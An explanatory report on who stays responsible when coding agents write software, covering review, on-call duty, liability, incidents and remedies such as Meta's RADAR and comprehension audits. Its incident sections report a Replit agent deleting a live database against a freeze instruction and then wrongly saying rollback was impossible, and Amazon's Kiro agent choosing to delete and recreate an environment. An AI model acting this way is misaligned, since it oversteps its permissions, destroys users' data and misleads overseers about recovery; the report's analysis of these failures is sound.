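This problem is acute for open-source maintainers because a contributor can submit a change and disappear, leaving them to maintain it. Agents have made submitting changes much easier without reducing the maintenance work as much.

The Linux kernel project asks contributors to add an "Assisted-by" tag to changes they made with AI tools, as Treude and Baltes (2026) report in *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* A much older rule requires contributors to add a "Signed-off-by" line to certify that they have the right to submit the code. Under the kernel's guidance on coding assistants, only people may add this line, and whoever signs must review the AI's code and take full responsibility for it.

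The project behind Ghostty, a terminal program, automatically closes pull requests from anyone a maintainer hasn't vouched for. According to the project, writing code used to take enough effort to discourage careless contributions, and agents have removed that obstacle. Vouching gives contributors a reputation to protect, but it doesn't show whether they have read the code their agent wrote for each change.

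Other projects have drawn the line elsewhere:

- LLVM, which makes tools for building programs, bans agents from acting in its online spaces without human approval.
- The programming language Rust accepts AI-written changes only if the contributor discloses the AI's role and has arranged the change beforehand. The change also can't be critical.
- The web browser Ladybird accepts code only from its own maintainers.
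- OpenAI's repository for Codex takes no outside code at all, on the grounds that Codex makes the writing fairly easy.

If writing the code is the easy part, a maintainer may prefer a good description of the problem to a finished change. The maintainer can then have an agent write the code and will at least know what the agent was asked to do.

Treude and Baltes reviewed 50 documents about the future of pull requests, published between October 2025 and October 2026. Maintainers wrote nine of them. All nine discussed what projects should expect from contributors, and seven discussed accountability, but none contained complaints about the volume of changes or the load on infrastructure. The sample isn't representative, and vendors wrote 22 of the documents. None of the documents tested whether any proposed or adopted measure improves review, so we don't know whether a person who signs for an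 agent's change checks it more carefully than one who doesn't.

### Whether collective ownership still works

One reply is that software never needed individual owners. Many teams practise collective ownership, in which anyone may change any part of the code and the whole team is responsible for it. No single person has ever understood all of a large system. If teams could work this way before agents, perhaps they can also do so with agents.

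Microsoft Office engineers deliberately avoided strong individual ownership and moved between parts of the product, but they made sure that an expert in each area knew about and approved every change there. The engineers whom Greiler and colleagues interviewed worried when they discovered that many people had been changing a file without their knowledge, but not when many people changed a file by design.

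Ownership in Office was also less collective in practice than the policy suggests. In a given release, nearly three quarters of the files that changed had a single person who made almost all of their changes. Colleagues were free to edit each other's files, but usually somebody still knew a file well.

*From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt* (2026) argues that teams have relied on enough shared understanding to change a system safely, even though nobody understood all of it. People gained much of that understanding by writing the code, and added to it by reviewing the code. When an agent writes a change, review is the obvious substitute for what people would have learned by writing it, but practitioners in the study by Agarwal and colleagues warned that shallow review leaves a team with code that many people have merged and nobody really owns.

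Collective ownership can therefore work with agents if someone who knows each area still reads the changes to it. Ana's team could have managed as long as either Ana or Ben understood the retry code. But if the code belongs to everyone, each of them can more easily assume that the other understands it.

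## On-call duty and blame after a failure

When the alert about the double charges goes off, it wakes only Chen. Teams arrange on-call duty this way because if the alert went to everyone, each engineer could stay in bed and hope that a colleague would get up, as in the volunteer's dilemma. Sending it to one named person solves that problem, though it can return when that person needs help.

Many companies also put the people who build a service on call for it. Werner Vogels, Amazon's chief technology officer, described the principle in 2006 as "You build it, you run it." The usual alternative was to hand finished software to a separate operations team, which was then woken at night to deal with other people's mistakes. Developers on call for their own code learn how it fails and have a personal incentive to be careful.

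### What a bad night costs the author

Suppose an extra check would lower the chance that a change causes a night-time failure from 3% to 1%, and Ana dislikes such a night as much as ten hours of extra work. If she is always on call, the check saves her an average of 0.02 × 10 hours, or 12 minutes. In general, the check is worth her while when

d × s × W > e

where d is the drop in the chance of failure, s is the chance that she is on call when the failure happens, W is the cost of a bad night and e is the effort of checking.

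If six engineers take turns, s is one sixth and the saving falls to two minutes. So the selfish reason was already weak in most teams before they used agents. Careful authors presumably also cared about their customers and didn't want to face Chen the next morning.

Alerts don't wake an agent, so the prospect of one at night can affect its code only through the people who use it. Ana may still be on call, but checking the agent's code takes her longer than checking her own. If she had written the retry code herself, thinking through what happens when a reply gets lost might have taken five minutes. She has to read the agent's code first, which might take 20. If she expected checking to save her 12 minutes later, she would check her own code but not the agent's.

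An agent can write careful code without fear. An engineer who has dealt with double charges at 3 a.m. will probably remember to guard against them for years, and a team can get a similar effect by adding a line to the agent's standing instructions. But this works only for failures that somebody has already traced and written down.

### Chen's night

Chen's first job is to stop the double charges, and the quickest way is usually a rollback, which returns the service to an earlier version. But the retry change is two weeks old, and going back that far would also remove the many changes merged since, perhaps including a security fix. The old version may also not work with a database that has changed in the meantime. Chen could undo only the retry change, but would need to know that it caused the double charges and that nothing newer depends on it. Pausing all payments would also work, but it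 would stop all sales.

More changes make each of these steps harder. InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026) reports that Spotify adapted its testing, monitoring and rollback capacity to the higher volume. When a team merges twice as many changes, rolling back two weeks of changes discards twice as much work, and an on-call engineer has twice as many possible causes to check.

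An old fault is also hard to find because engineers tend to suspect whatever changed last. Ordinary changes can cause this trouble too. Microsoft's office services went down for about a day on 12 November 2026, and according to the company's early explanation, a network upgrade had introduced a fault that lay dormant until a later change exposed it. Roda notes in *When nobody checks the work* that neither this outage nor the halt to US flight departures the next day has any known link to AI.

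Once Chen suspects the retry change, Ana is the obvious person to call. She can explain what she asked for, but if she never read the code, she can't say whether it is safe to remove. Ben may know no more than she does. An agent can read the code and describe what it does within minutes, which may be more useful than waking either of them. But it can't tell Chen whether Ana promised another team that failed payments would now retry automatically.

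The missing guard also makes refunds harder. If every payment had a unique label, Chen could look for labels that the bank had charged twice. Without labels, two $12 charges a minute apart could be a retry or two separate purchases, and Chen would have to check them against the service's own record of retries, if it kept one.

### Explaining without punishment

After a failure like this, many teams hold a blameless review, in which they work out what happened without punishing anyone for an honest mistake. John Allspaw described the practice at the online marketplace Etsy in 2012. Engineers there gave a detailed account of what they had done, seen, expected and assumed, without fear of punishment. Teams avoid punishment because people who fear for their jobs will leave out details the company needs.

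The company needs to know how much of the diff Ben read and what he concluded when the AI reviewer flagged nothing. The approval doesn't record either. If Ben expects punishment, his safest answer is that he reviewed the change and missed the flaw. If he doesn't, he may admit that he skimmed it because the AI reviewer had found nothing. That admission is probably the best evidence of diffusion of responsibility a team can get from a single failure, although Ben could be mistaken about his own reasons.

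Under Bovens's definition of accountability, a blameless review removes only one kind of consequence, punishment, and leaves the duty to explain. Ben still has to answer questions, and his colleagues can still conclude that he shouldn't have approved the change. But if they accept "the agent wrote it" as the whole explanation, nobody has had to account for the failure.

Punishment can deter only mistakes that people foresee, and Ben thought he was approving a routine change. People might still take less care if they know they won't be punished, but blameless reviews don't have to protect recklessness. If Ben had approved every change for a year without opening one, his manager could deal with that separately from the review.

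### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a system they had little control over. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, but a moral crumple zone protects the technology, and often the company behind it, at a person's expense.

One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, which early accounts largely blamed on the operators. A light on their control panel showed only that the system had signalled a valve to close, but the valve had stuck open. Passing tests can mislead a reviewer in much the same way.

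Whether Ben fits the description depends on how much control he had. If he knew about payments and had a free afternoon, he could have found the flaw or refused to approve the change, so some of the blame is fair. If he had 30 changes to review in two hours and a manager who tracked his speed, he had formal authority but little real control. A company that requires his approval under those conditions gets somebody to blame but little protection against bad changes, even if nobody planned this.

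Chen had no control over the change and would fit the description if the company blamed the on-call engineer for the damage. The blame could be indirect. A manager might accept that Chen didn't cause the double charges but ask why it took three hours to stop them, even though most of that time went on working out code that nobody could explain.

The ploeh blog's *Who is liable for code written by LLMs?* predicts that the scapegoat will usually be a junior person. Its example is James Liang, a Volkswagen engineer who went to prison over the company's emissions scandal. But Liang pleaded guilty to taking part in a deliberate fraud, so his case is weak evidence of what would happen to an engineer who missed a bug.

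### Replit's deleted database

In July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was trying out an agent from Replit, whose product builds software from plain-language descriptions. He had declared a freeze and told the agent not to proceed without his approval. The agent still deleted his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, as Fortune (2025) reported from his posts.

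Lemkin never gave permission for the deletion, but the platform let an agent working on unfinished software reach live data, so his instruction was the only barrier. Nobody checked the command before it ran. The agent then told him that a rollback wouldn't work. According to Vanlightly, Lemkin tried one anyway and got his data back.

The agent produced an apology for "a catastrophic failure on my part" and attributed its actions partly to panic. The apology sounds like an acceptance of responsibility, but the agent had nothing to lose by it. Its explanation may also be inaccurate, since it was wrong about the rollback.

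Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, accepted the blame for the company. He called the deletion "unacceptable" and announced that Replit would separate development and live databases. NDTV reports that he also promised Lemkin a refund and an investigation. So Lemkin didn't become a moral crumple zone, perhaps partly because he was a customer with a large audience. Diffusion of responsibility doesn't explain the case well, because Lemkin was working alone and had told the agent to stop.

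### Amazon's outages

The Financial Times reported that a system at AWS, Amazon's cloud business, went down for 13 hours in December 2025. According to GeekWire, the newspaper's sources said that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make changes, and that it had decided to "delete and recreate the environment".

Amazon blamed "user error" and denied that AI was the cause. It said the outage affected a single spending-tracking service in one of 39 regions and prompted no customer inquiries. An engineer had been using a role with broader permissions than expected, according to a statement quoted by The Stack. PYMNTS's *AWS Denies Report That Service Outage Was Caused by AI Coding Tool* reports that Amazon also said Kiro asks for authorisation by default and users configure what it may do.

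These accounts are compatible, because the engineers could have chosen to let Kiro act without realising how much it could do. A senior employee told the Financial Times that the engineers had let the agent resolve the issue "without intervention", so apparently nobody checked the decision. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for access to production.

Amazon argued that the same thing could have happened with any tool, or by hand. Gizmodo replied that a person could have made the error, but in this case an agent did. Calling it user error also leaves out whoever set up the role, who may not have been the person using it. Amazon publicly blamed people rather than a product it sells, which resembles a moral crumple zone. But it didn't name anyone, and the safeguard it described changes the process instead of punishing a person.

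Amazon's retail website had four severe incidents in one week in March 2026, including a six-hour checkout outage. Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, cites a Financial Times report that an internal document had listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents. According to the report, someone deleted the reference before a meeting about the incidents.

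Amazon said that none of the incidents involved AI-written code and only one involved AI tools. In that one, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon still called the cause "unrelated to AI", arguing that its systems had let a user's error spread too far. I find this hard to accept because the bad advice was evidently one of the causes, even if better safeguards would have limited the damage.

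The engineer apparently had permission to act, and Amazon's statement doesn't mention anyone checking the advice. Amazon blamed the engineering team's error and its own systems. The outdated wiki may be the best candidate for diffusion of responsibility here, since people often leave a shared page for someone else to update.

Amazon's response is also in dispute. *'Proceed with caution'* (Rogelberg, 2026) describes a reported rule that junior and mid-level engineers would need a more senior engineer to sign off on their AI-assisted changes. Amazon says it introduced no such requirement. Other reports, based on internal documents, describe a 90-day "code safety reset" for about 335 critical retail systems (The Safety Mag's *Amazon imposes 90 day 'code safety reset' after outages*), with two reviews required before deployment (NDTV). Amazon's denial could be consistent with these reports if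 the reset covered every change to those systems, whether or not AI was involved.

### Whether failures rise with AI use

We can't estimate how often AI causes failures from these cases, because nobody reports on-call shifts when nothing goes wrong. The best-known survey data come from DORA, Google's research programme on software delivery. In its 2025 survey, people with higher AI adoption reported less stable software delivery, but also better code and greater effectiveness at work (Google, 2025). About 5,000 people took part, according to TechTarget.

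Google Cloud (2025) suggests that AI speeds up development and exposes weaknesses later in the process, such as poor automated testing. This is plausible, but the survey only found correlations in self-reported data, and the effects were small. 61% of respondents had never used AI in an "agent mode" that can make changes without direct oversight, so the results are mostly about chat and autocomplete.

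Google's measure of adoption also combined how much people relied on AI, how often they used it and how much they trusted it, so it can't show whether instability comes from trusting AI too much or just from using it. Google's *The ROI of AI-assisted Software Development* (2026) tells companies to expect a temporary period of instability and a "verification tax" of time spent reviewing generated code. It is a guide to estimating costs and benefits, so it doesn't settle whether trust or use causes the instability.

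*AI code causes real world production outages* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports a survey of 300 engineering leaders at large US and UK companies. Of these, 81% said their organisation had had a production incident linked to AI coding tools in the previous six months. Undo, which commissioned the research, sells debugging tools and so benefits if companies worry about bugs.

Even if the figure is accurate, it doesn't show that AI makes code less reliable. Suppose AI contributes to 30% of a company's changes and is as error-prone as people. If the company has five incidents in six months, the chance that AI contributed to at least one is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%. A large company that uses AI heavily would almost certainly have an AI-linked incident eventually.

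Data collected directly from companies' systems show different trends. Faros, which sells engineering analytics, reports that the ratio of incidents to pull requests more than tripled, rising by 242.7%. DX, another vendor, reports that many organisations' change failure rates now swing by up to three percentage points around a benchmark of 4%. Tripling a 4% rate would put it far outside that range, though the two companies measure different things. *Your AI software factory has an inventory problem* (Confident Commit, 2026) describes data from the testing company CircleCI that suggest improvement. By August 2026, the success rate of automated builds of teams' main code had recovered from a five-year low.

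On-call engineers care about the number of failures as well as the rate. If a company doubles its changes and cuts the failure rate by a third, it has a third more failures. An on-call engineer could therefore be called out more often even while AI makes each change less likely to fail.

### Agents that investigate failures

An agent could shorten those nights because it can search logs and compare recent changes much faster than a tired engineer. Claude's diagnosis of crashing training jobs at Anthropic shows how useful this can be. But if an agent investigates, Chen could also defer to it.

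In the survey sponsored by Undo, 93% of leaders said that an AI hallucination had led to a wrong diagnosis of a problem's root cause. The figure doesn't measure how often this happened or how often AI got the diagnosis right, and engineers working alone also misdiagnose failures. The Amazon and Replit incidents are better evidence of what can go wrong, because we know that Amazon's engineer followed bad advice based on an outdated wiki and that Lemkin ignored Replit's incorrect advice that a rollback was impossible.

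An agent can be worth using even if Chen trusts it too much. Suppose Chen would need 60 minutes to find the cause alone. The agent produces a diagnosis in five minutes and is right 80% of the time. Checking the diagnosis takes another ten minutes, and following a wrong one wastes 90 minutes before Chen starts over.

| What Chen does | Average time to find the cause |
|---|---|
| Investigates alone | 60 minutes |
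| Follows the agent without checking | 35 minutes |
| Checks the agent's diagnosis first | 27 minutes |

Under these assumptions, Chen should use the agent and check its work, but even using it without checking is better than not using it. That changes if a wrong diagnosis does more than waste time. For example, if Chen lets the agent make its own repair and it deletes the payment records, the damage could easily outweigh the time saved over many nights.

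This is automation complacency more than diffusion of responsibility, since the on-call rota still names Chen. Diffusion could return if the agent received every alert first and woke a person only when it couldn't solve the problem. Chen might then pay less attention to warning signs during the day, assuming the agent was handling them. Nobody has published a good test of this, such as randomly giving some on-call engineers an agent and comparing how quickly and correctly they resolve failures.

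### Legal liability

A company can't easily escape liability by blaming its agent. In 2024, a tribunal in British Columbia rejected Air Canada's argument that it wasn't responsible for wrong information its website's chatbot gave. The decision doesn't bind other courts, but it reflects the ordinary view that a business is responsible for the tools it uses. A California law that took effect in January 2026 bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that it caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that they weren't careless or that the system didn't cause the harm.

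New EU product liability rules, which member states have to apply from 9 December 2026, treat software as a product. They let people claim compensation for injury, damaged property or lost personal data without proving that the maker was careless. The rules don't cover purely financial losses such as double charging, so Chen's customers would have to rely on contract, consumer or payment law. In practice, most would ask for a refund or dispute the second charge through their bank.

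Ana, Ben and Chen are unlikely to have to pay. Employers are generally liable for mistakes employees make in the course of their work, and customers have little reason to sue an engineer when they can recover the money from the company. An engineer who knowingly broke the law could be prosecuted, as Liang was. For an honest mistake, the more realistic risk is losing a job or a promotion, which usually depends less on liability law than on how the company treats the person whose name is on the approval.

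## Ways to keep someone responsible

A team needs to know which problem it has before it chooses a rule. If responsibility is diffuse, the team has to make clear who must act. Complacent reviewers need a reason to examine changes carefully, while overloaded reviewers need less to read. If no one on the team understands the code, at least one person has to learn it. Most rules help with only one or two of these problems, and researchers have tested very few of the rules.

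| Arrangement | Main problem it addresses | Evidence so far | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One named reviewer | Diffusion | Randomised trial of speed, not care | Experts get too many requests |
| The invoker doesn't count as independent | Diffusion | No test | Many more reviews |
| A person reads before seeing the agent's review | Complacency | No test of the order | Reviewers' time |
| Rotating reviewers and auditing long runs of approvals | Complacency | No test | Less familiarity with the code |
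| People review only risky changes | Overload | Large rollout, no fair comparison | Nobody reads a misjudged change |
| One owner for a batch | Overload | No test | Most changes go unread |
| A statement from the invoker | Diffusion | Surveys of reviewers | A few minutes per change |
| Senior sign-off | Lost understanding | No published results | Senior engineers' time |
| On-call duty for people who merge | Diffusion | No test | More broken nights |
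| Comprehension audits | Lost understanding | No test | About 50 hours of work per audit |

### Who reviews the change

A team can name one reviewer without giving up group requests. The author sends the change to a group, and if no member takes it within, say, an hour, software picks someone. The reviewer must approve the change, refuse it or pass it to a named colleague. Naming a reviewer sped up reviews in Meta's trial, but Firefox changes that went to a group caused fewer regressions, perhaps because members volunteered for code they knew. Letting the group choose first might keep both benefits. The rule stops requests from going unanswered, but it doesn't make anyone read more carefully. It also needs a cap on each person's queue, or the same few experts will get most of the requests.

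The person who invokes the agent also shouldn't review the change. *Bridging the Gap on AI-Assisted Scientific Software Development Through Transparency and Traceability* (2026) describes a project that follows a nuclear industry quality standard, which requires someone other than the originator to verify the work. The project treats the person directing the agent as the author, no matter how much of the code the agent produced. Under the same rule, Ana couldn't verify the retry change.

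Requiring someone other than the invoker to approve an agent's change would create a lot of work, and no study has compared defects with and without this rule. In the projects that Agarwal and colleagues sampled, the invoker was the only person who had examined 40.1% of agents' changes, and all of those would have needed another reviewer. A one-person project couldn't comply. The platform also has to record who invoked the agent, because otherwise the invoker could approve a change that the agent had submitted from its own account.

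Because reviewers became more likely to approve changes as they gained experience with agents, *Habituation at the Gate* proposes rotating them so that nobody reviews too large a share of agents' changes. It also proposes a second review when someone approves many changes in a row, and a dashboard that shows reviewers their own approval rates and the defects that got through review.

Rotating reviewers has a serious drawback, because reviewers give much more useful comments on code they have reviewed before. A team could rotate among three people who know the payments code, but rotating across the whole company would probably do more harm than good. Long runs of approvals are weak evidence of carelessness. Someone who reads carefully and approves 95% of changes has a 36% chance of approving any given 20 in a row, and a careless reviewer can break a run by asking for a trivial correction.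 Having a second person re-review a few randomly chosen approved changes, regardless of who approved them, would be more informative.

### Reading before the agent's review

Tufano and colleagues suggest showing human reviewers the AI review only after they submit their own comments. That way, they can't treat a lack of AI comments as evidence that the code is safe, and the AI's comments can't draw them to particular lines.

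The suggestion is plausible, but nobody in their experiment read first and saw the AI review afterwards. Ben would still know that an agent was checking the change, so hiding its comments should reduce complacency more than diffusion of responsibility. He would also spend time on small errors that the AI reviewer could have found, which is why Tufano and colleagues don't expect this order to save time.

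The invoker could deal with those small errors first. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, a study of developers at Microsoft, recommends that code authors go through an AI review before submitting a change. Ana would fix what it found, and Ben would receive a cleaner diff with no AI comments attached. The developers rated moving work back to code authors among the most helpful strategies, along with company support for reviewing. Using AI for review wasn't associated with less difficulty keeping up. These findings come from developers' own reports, so they don't show that reviewers caught more flaws.

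### Saving human review for risky changes

A team can reduce overload by letting software approve safe changes and sending people the rest. Adams, Banga and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta*, describe the largest known example, a system called RADAR. It handles a change written by a person in four steps:

1. It checks that the author has a suitable role and belongs to an on-call rota. It also excludes some code, such as code covered by US financial reporting law.
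2. A model estimates how likely the change is to cause an incident. By default, only the safest 5% qualify.
3. An AI reviewer reads the code. It accepts the change only if every edit falls into a safe category, such as removing unused code, and its confidence is at least eight out of ten.
4. The author can merge at once, and a person reviews the change afterwards. If the change also passes a stricter check, nobody has to review it.

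An agent's change can qualify to merge after a delay if it is among the safest 20%, or the safest 50% when it comes from a source with a good record. A person can object during the delay.

RADAR has reviewed more than 535,000 changes and merged more than 331,000. The changes it reviewed caused incidents at a fiftieth of the rate of other changes, and engineers reversed them a third as often. But RADAR selects changes that are unlikely to fail, so these figures don't show that it reviews better than people do. Adams and colleagues give an example in which the riskiest 10% of changes include 60% of those that cause incidents. The other 90% would then cause incidents at less than a thirteenth of the rate of the riskiest 10%, even if people reviewed both groups in the same way.

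Experts at Meta also examined the incidents and apparently concluded that a human reviewer wouldn't have caught any of them. This evidence is more relevant, though it is hard to judge afterwards what a reviewer would have noticed. The results suggest that a company can stop reading many routine changes without much harm if it selects them carefully.

RADAR's AI reviewer treats defensive programming and better error handling as signs of safety. A system like it might have approved the retry change, which could look like either. A team that handles payments should therefore list its sensitive code in advance and require human review for every change there, whatever the risk score. Someone also has to be responsible for the list, or each engineer may assume that a colleague is updating it.

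### One owner for a batch

Romanchuk and Bondar list three ways to avoid a responsibility vacuum. Only making one person responsible for a whole batch of changes keeps both the agents' speed and a person who answers for the result.

If an agent made 300 similar changes to replace an outdated library, the batch owner would approve the instructions, read a sample of the results, merge the changes in stages and stop the batch if failures rose. The owner would be responsible for how the team produced and checked the changes, without claiming to understand all 300 diffs.

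Romanchuk and Bondar offer no data on whether this works, but RADAR already assesses some changes by their source. Meta's engineers write instructions, called runbooks, for particular kinds of change. Changes from a runbook can merge without human review only after the runbook has a 60-day record with no incidents and few reversals, and only a limited number can merge each day. A team could copy this and add a named owner for each runbook.

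Batch ownership suits similar changes. The retry change was a one-off, and putting it in a batch called "this week's payment changes" would have made it easier to miss.

### What the invoker has to declare

In an invoker's statement, the person who asked an agent for a change writes what they asked it to do, what they checked and what they didn't check. The statement can prevent a misunderstanding in which the reviewer assumes that the invoker has checked the code and the invoker assumes that the reviewer will. The list of what the invoker didn't check is probably the most useful part, because it shows the reviewer which code nobody has looked at.

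*Who Pays the Review Cost?* reports on a survey of 239 practitioners. Before reviewing AI-written code, 41.8% look for evidence that a known person will maintain it, 32.2% look for an explicit statement of ownership, and 66.5% want the tests to pass. Some respondents proposed evidence suited to the type of change, such as a plan for undoing a database update. For the retry change, this evidence could be a test in which the bank's reply gets lost.

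A weaker measure is to only label the code as AI-written. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a laboratory study in which 28 developers searched and verified more, and repaired the code better, when they knew a machine had generated it. But the effect may fade once nearly every change carries the label, and the label doesn't identify who is responsible for the code.

Nobody has tested whether a full statement makes people who invoke agents check more. Ana could have her agent write the statement, and a convincing list of checks could lead Ben to read less of the code. A stricter rule would require Ana to understand the code before submitting it. A student quoted in *Comprehension Debt in GenAI-Assisted Software Engineering Projects* rewrote AI-generated code and made sure they understood it before using it. Such a rule might be reasonable for ten lines that handle payments,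 but it would give up much of the time an agent saves.

### Senior sign-off and on-call duty

Requiring senior sign-off sends a change to someone more likely to understand it. *Vibe Coding* (2026) presents Amazon's reported safety reset, with two-person review for critical systems, as the most prominent example of companies relying on expert reviewers. There are no published results from the reset. If agents produce 30 changes a day and two senior engineers can each verify six, they can sign off only 12 responsibly, so the rule has to be limited to sensitive code. Junior engineers may also check less because they expect a senior colleague to look. Seniority is also a poor substitute for knowing the code, since a junior engineer who has spent a year on payments may spot a missing guard faster than a senior one who has never worked on them.

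Putting everyone who merges changes on the on-call rota gives them a personal reason to be careful. Meta makes on-call duty one of many conditions for skipping review, so RADAR's results don't show that on-call duty itself helps.

The earlier calculation suggests that the incentive may be too weak for agents' code, which takes longer to check. A team could strengthen it by making Ana the backup for any failure in her own changes for a month, though even that might not persuade her. On-call duty may be more useful for what it teaches than as an incentive. Having Ana on the phone would also help Chen, if Ana knows something about the code.

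### Comprehension audits

An approval doesn't show whether anybody understands a change. To find out, Bodkin and colleagues propose asking the people responsible. Their proposal for comprehension audits, published in October 2026, is for companies that develop the most advanced AI. An audit covers a "contribution", a piece of work with a single purpose, such as adding a new dataset. It can include many pull requests or hundreds of agent runs.

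The auditors should ideally come from outside the company but have access to its code and records. They choose some contributions at random and others because of warning signs, such as a fall in review comments. They study the work without telling the people who did it. If they decide to proceed, they call a meeting at short notice so nobody has time to prepare.

The audit meeting resembles an oral exam and might last up to 90 minutes. Contributors can use AI tools to find and display their work, but not to analyse it or produce answers. They also have to say if they learned something only after finishing the work, because the audit tests what they understood at the time.

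Contributors need to thoroughly understand the design, how the code behaves and how they made their decisions, and to know the main results well. They don't have to explain why an AI model behaves as it does if nobody in the field knows. No one has to know everything, but each important aspect must have at least one contributor who can answer for it.

There are three grades:

- **Pass:** the contributors show adequate understanding of everything the auditors examined.
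- **Conditional pass:** there is a gap in a less critical part, perhaps because someone has left, and the team must fix it by a deadline.
- **Failure:** the contributors don't understand something important, or show a general pattern of poor understanding.

After a failure, the company must pause every release that depends on the work, including internal releases, until the auditors confirm that the contributors have closed the gap. The contributors can appeal to a review board, but the pause normally continues during the appeal. If the meeting doesn't take place in time, the same restrictions apply until it does. After repeated failures, a whole department can lose its right to release anything and be forced to withdraw earlier releases.

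Bodkin and colleagues illustrate the method with an invented team whose software automatically picks the best version of a model. The team explains the design well. When the auditor asks what happens to a test run that stops early, the team lead says the software excludes it. A colleague looks at the code and finds that the software instead fills in the missing scores with typical ones, so an unfinished run could win. Nobody knows whether this has ever happened. The team fails, even though every pull request had a review and all the tests passed.

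In a second invented case, an engineer reruns a test that gave a strange result, never finds the cause and draws a doubtful conclusion. The team passes the audit because the engineer can explain what happened and what remains unknown. The audit is a test of understanding, and managers deal with poor judgement as they ordinarily would.

### How many audits a company needs

Auditors can't examine everything, so they need to know how many contributions to sample. Let f be the share of contributions that would fail an audit. If the auditors choose at random and failures are independent, each audit has a 1 − f chance of finding nothing wrong, and n audits all find nothing with probability (1 − f)^n. To have at least a probability d of finding one failure, they need

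1 − (1 − f)^n ≥ d

Rearranging gives (1 − f)^n ≤ 1 − d. Taking logarithms and dividing by ln(1 − f), which is negative and so reverses the inequality, gives

n = ln(1 − d) / ln(1 − f), rounded up

For f = 25% and d = 99%, this is 4.605 / 0.288, or just over 16, so the auditors need 17 audits.

| Share that would fail | 50% chance of finding one | 90% chance | 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 3 | 9 | 17 |
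| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 |
| 5% | 14 | 45 | 90 |
| 1% | 69 | 230 | 459 |

The method is good at revealing widespread ignorance but poor at finding rare gaps. Even 17 passes in a row wouldn't rule out gaps, because if 10% of contributions would fail an audit, there is still about a 17% chance that 17 audits find no failures.

The formula also assumes that auditors notice every gap. If 10% of contributions have a serious gap but auditors recognise only half of them, they will detect gaps in only 5% of the contributions they audit, and will need 90 audits instead of 44 for a 99% chance of finding at least one. Failures may not be independent either, since one team might understand none of its work while the others understand all of theirs. Auditors should therefore spread the sample across teams.

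A batch owner can use the same formula. If 5% of the 300 library changes are faulty, an owner who reads 45 at random has at least a 90% chance of finding a faulty one, assuming they recognise it.

### Whether the audits would work

No laboratory has piloted comprehension audits. Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to giving outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, but neither has committed to having them test what its staff understand.

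Bodkin and colleagues propose a three-month pilot in which auditors would conduct 22 audits but could not stop releases. Two auditors would grade each contribution separately, to see whether they agree at least 90% of the time. The pilot would take about 1,000 hours of auditors' time and 150 hours of staff time, or roughly 52 hours per audit. At that rate, 90 audits would take about 4,700 hours, a small expense for a company spending billions on AI research. If the auditors found few gaps, it would be unclear whether the staff understood their work or the auditors had missed the problems.

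The prospect of an audit might also make people learn their work better. The pilots did no better under imposed accountability, which is a reason for doubt. But they didn't face a pause in their work, and a blocked release is a much stronger incentive.

Responsibility could also diffuse within the audited team. Since only one contributor has to understand each part, each can leave a difficult part to the others, as the invented team may have done with unfinished runs. The audit would reveal this afterwards, but the team could prevent it by deciding in advance who will answer for each part.

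Full audits are too expensive for most software teams, and Bodkin and colleagues leave wider use to future research. A payments team could try a much smaller check, in which a colleague picks a merged change at random each week and asks its invoker and approver to spend 15 minutes explaining it without AI. If a quarter of changes would fail this check, the team would have at least a 90% chance of finding one within nine weeks. For the retry change, the colleague could ask what happens when the bank's reply gets lost.

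### Agents that help people stay responsible

An agent can also make it easier for people to answer for a change. The simplest way is to keep a record of what the invoker wanted. *Tracybot* (Albu, Rosa and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that saves the conversation behind each agent-written change. A developer can click on a line of code to see the request that produced it, the plan that came before and any earlier requests that changed that line. The tool can turn the conversation into a record of the decision, but it leaves the reasons and consequences for a person to write.

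With this tool, Ben could have seen that Ana never mentioned double charging, though he might not have noticed the omission. Of 24 survey participants, 21 gave the tool at least four out of six for how clearly it represented a developer's intent, but they judged it from screenshots and most had little professional experience. Albu and colleagues haven't tested whether the tool helps anyone understand a change.

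Treude and Baltes plan to test what information helps developers find defects when they review agents' changes. Developers will see either the diff alone or the diff with the original prompt, a short summary of the reasons, or the full record of the agent's work. A summary would be quicker to read than the full record, but in the nuclear software project, AI-written summaries left out or obscured some of the agent's decisions.

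Software can also find the right person to ask. The best evidence is Meta's trial of named reviewers, although the software only ranked likely reviewers and wasn't an agent in the current sense. An agent could detect that a change affects payments, find out who last dealt with a double charge and check that this person isn't on holiday.

An ambitious way to keep approvers responsible is to have an agent question them. *Code Review is a Conversation* (2026) proposes AI reviewers that ask questions about the code, respond to the answers, track unresolved issues and call in a person when necessary. Current AI reviewers typically point out a weakness and suggest a fix in the same comment, while people more often ask for clarification, according to *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026).

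Before Ben could approve a payment change, an agent might ask him what happens if the same request reaches the bank twice. The agent could ask this about every change that sends payments, so it wouldn't have to notice that a guard against duplicate payments was missing. Ben would have to think about the danger himself, unless he pasted the question into another agent and copied the reply. A colleague should therefore occasionally ask him to explain an answer in person. No trial has measured whether such questions help reviewers catch more flaws.

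### How good rules go wrong

People can start writing any required statement out of habit. Ana might write "checked all edge cases" on every change, just as Ben might approve every change with passing tests. Teams can slow this down by asking for details that differ from one change to the next and checking a few statements at random. If a tenth of the statements are false and a colleague can recognise the false ones, checking 22 gives at least a 90% chance of finding one.

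Naming one person can also create a scapegoat. Bodkin and colleagues try to avoid this by making the contributors collectively responsible and barring the company from punishing people for gaps in their understanding. For an ordinary reviewer, having enough power to carry out the duty probably matters more. Ben should answer for the retry change only if he had time to read it and could refuse it without getting into trouble. If he had 30 other changes waiting, the person who set his workload should answer for that.

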